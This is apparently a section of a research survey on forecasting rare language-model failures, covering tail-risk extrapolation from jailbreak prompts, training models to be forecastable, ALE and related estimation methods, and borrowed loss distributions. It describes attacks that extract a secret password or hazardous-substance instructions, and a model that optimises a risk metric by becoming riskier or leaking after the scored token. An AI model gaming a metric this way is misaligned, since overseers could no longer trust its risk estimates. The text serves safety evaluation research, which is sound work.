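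The main experiments used 100,000 generated prompts asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average, so a developer can't treat a factor of ten as a safe margin.

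Many prompts that are each unlikely to cause harm can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. All of their forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses.

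### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into parts. One part comes from random sampling, because another set of test prompts would give a different ten highest scores and so a different fitted line. With ten scores, this sampling error makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

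The highest scores may also not follow a straight line as prompts get rarer. The forecast will be too low if they rise more steeply than the line and too high if they level off. The ten highest scores from a small test often can't show which will happen.

The most worrying error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that reliably defeats the model's safety training. A million prompts in use would contain about a hundred of these, but a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts, and even a perfect fit could give a far lower probability of failure than the trick achieves.

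Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive word is a mild failure, but a developer who relied on such a forecast for a dangerous failure would underestimate the risk.

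### Training a model to be easier to forecast

A better forecasting formula won't help if ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare ones. In May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model so that the simple formula works. Their method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecasts the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error.

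A model can meet the goal of an accurate risk forecast by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk of ordinary prompts makes it more accurate. This happened in one version of a password game in which users try to extract a secret word. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore excludes any adjustment to a prompt's score that would make that prompt riskier.

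In the password game, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained on, the new training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for ordinary safety training. Both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, leaving little risk to forecast.

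The evidence is weaker for agents that take actions. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the method reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, while training the agent to do better reduced it 15-fold. The method did better only after the researchers also corrected both forecasts using past errors, which made the reductions 52-fold for the method and 26-fold for the training.

A gentler version, which barely changes the model, improved forecasts for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of WildChat prompts. It reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error was a little over half as large as before. This result is probably a better guide than the 60-fold one to what a developer could expect on natural prompts.

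Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in a way that the score doesn't measure. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. After training, it never leaked the password. The researchers could run this check because they knew what a later leak would look like. They also tested only the kinds of prompt used in training, so the results don't show that the method would work against a trick that training hadn't included.

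### Making a rare failure common

Developers can also alter a model so that it fails more often, then estimate how often the original would fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses unsafe versions of a model and corrects the result with importance weights, as in the road traffic simulations. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

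In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at several blends, and extrapolate the trend to estimate the original model's failure rate. In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues published a related method, ALE, that needs labelled outputs from only one altered version of the model.

The main example is a model fine-tuned, or trained further, to write secure code for comparing two secret strings. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time this takes can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand runs usually produce no failures, either before or after the fine-tuning, so they can't show whether it helped.

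ALE reverses the effect of the fine-tuning. Let p_M be the probability that the earlier model gives to a token and p_N the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. The altered model uses

ln p_α = ln p_M + α(ln p_M − ln p_N) − ln Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. A positive α goes further in the unsafe direction. Suppose the odds of the insecure choice are 1 to 1,000 in the earlier model and 1 to 10,000 in the fine-tuned one. Each step of α multiplies the odds by ten, so at α = 2 they are 1 to 10, and a hundred runs will produce several failures.

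For a single choice between two tokens, each equal step in α changes the odds by exactly the same factor. A whole program involves many tokens, so the logarithm of its failure rate is only approximately linear in α, and the line bends as failures approach 100%. ALE therefore scans a range of α and uses the overall change in the model's outputs to find a point just before the bend, without labelling any outputs. In the example, this point was α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

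The last step is to estimate the slope of the line at that point. Because the researchers know every token's probability, they can calculate how fast each failed program becomes more likely as α rises. The average over the 124 failures gives the slope. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so a small error in the slope can greatly change its estimated failure rate. The estimate is about one in 58,000 if the rate falls to a fifth with each step, but one in 17,000 if it falls to a quarter.

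### How the estimates compared with direct counts

Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE on 41 failure rates that they had also measured by direct counting, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the counted rate in 37 cases, at rates down to a few in 100,000. This is strong evidence for ALE on the kind of task they tested, but 29 of the 41 rates came from short expressions like the string comparison, where the failure takes one form.

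The other 12 came from longer functions that can fail in several ways. For these, an altered model may fail differently from the original. Four of the 12 show what can happen:

| Direct failure rate | Original's failures also seen in the altered model | Extrapolated rate / direct rate | Reweighted rate / direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
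| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The last column uses the same altered outputs but weights each failure by its probability in the original model. This works well when the altered model produces the original's failures. In the first row, the altered model produced none of them, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Extrapolation was close there but about eight times too low in the second row. A developer can't know the second column in advance, because it requires the direct count that ALE is meant to replace.

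The researchers included a rate only if direct counting had found at least five failures, so nobody has checked ALE on failures as rare as one in 10 million, where a developer would need it most. The tests also used only one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code, while an agent that works for hours and reacts to its surroundings has many more ways to fail.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which samples only from the original model rather than an altered one, so any failures it finds are ones the original model produced. The method periodically shifts effort towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. It relies on identifying those responses before the failure occurs, so a failure that gives no sign until the last few tokens would still be rare in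 the sample.

### What carries over to the next version

ALE transfers failure data between two closely related versions of a model. Both versions must divide text into the same tokens, and the developer needs the token probabilities of both. ALE doesn't provide a way to transfer a failure rate from one generation of models to the next, when the training data, tokens and tools may all change.

Results from one model need adjusting even when they are applied to a closely related one. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tuned versions of the same model on the same prompt. As α increased, the failure rate rose faster in some versions than in others, so a slope measured on one version would have been wrong for another. The six curves nearly coincided when the failure rate was plotted against how far the outputs had moved from the base model's. This suggests that some of the pattern carries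 over between versions, but the evidence covers only one prompt, one failure and one starting model.

Failure rates can also change quickly between releases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published results that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of challenging conversations about self-harm until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By these estimates, a rate measured in July would have been more than seven times too high by October.

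A developer could pool failure records from old and new versions of a system, as nuclear analysts pool records from different plants. Suppose the old version failed 30 times in 3 million runs and the new one has not failed in 100,000. If the failure rate were unchanged, the new version would still have a 37% chance of no failures, so the test is weak evidence that the update helped. Pooling the records gives about one failure in 103,000 runs, almost the same as the old rate. If the update had doubled the rate, the new version would have a 14% chance of no failures, and the pooled estimate would be about half the true rate. The old record should therefore get little weight unless earlier updates are known to have changed the rate only slightly.

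Descriptions of old failures are easier to reuse than failure rates. If an agent deletes a database, the developer can turn the incident into a test and run it on every new version. However, passing the test may show only that the new version handles that case. Attacks optimised against an old model may also work poorly against a new one. Schwarzer and Niekum generated new attacks for their later tests on models of different sizes.

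### Borrowing losses from other fields

Failure counts don't measure the losses that failures cause, and there is little data on losses from AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing the distribution of losses from a similar process until enough AI data exists. For example, an analyst could start with the loss record of ordinary warehouse robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure to represent the AI. Alternatively, the analyst could start with the old distribution unchanged, then refit it as AI data arrives, checking each time whether its shape still fits.

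Perrier demonstrates this with an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Picking takes 10 units of time on average without AI. With AI it usually takes 8, but there is a 2% chance of a very long delay. If such a delay averages 100 units, picking with AI takes 9.8 units on average, which is slightly faster. At a 3% chance of delay, it takes 10.8 and is slower. Whether AI speeds up picking therefore depends on the chance of a long delay, which Perrier assumed.

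The results also depend on how the stages affect one another. Perrier simulated this in two ways and compared the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Using AI only in the warehouse reduced this loss from 50 to 45 in one simulation and raised it from 130 to 166 in the other. One of the assumptions also seems mistaken. The AI demand forecaster's rare "extreme" errors average 3.7, while its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones.

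Real data would correct some of these assumptions quickly. If the robot picked 149 orders without a long delay, the analyst could reject a 2% chance of delay at 95% confidence. Rejecting a one in a million chance of a fire would take about 3 million orders without a fire, so the borrowed figures for the most serious failures would remain in use longest.

The simulation doesn't test whether losses from AI resemble losses from the process it replaces, because all the simulation's figures are assumed. Automated cars offer a rough test. Applying the severity of human drivers' crashes to Waymo's crashes overestimated how many caused serious injuries by a factor of almost four, even though Waymo's cars and the human drivers were both in ordinary traffic.

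For AI agents, the similarity is also doubtful because agents that run the same model can fail together. Suppose 1,000 warehouses each have a mechanical robot that breaks down one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one robot fails each day. If the robots instead all run the same AI model and fail on the same unusual input, all 1,000 may stop on the same day, about once every three years. Each warehouse has the same loss distribution in both cases, so an insurer that used the distribution for mechanical robots could estimate each customer's risk correctly and still be unable to pay when all of them claimed at once.
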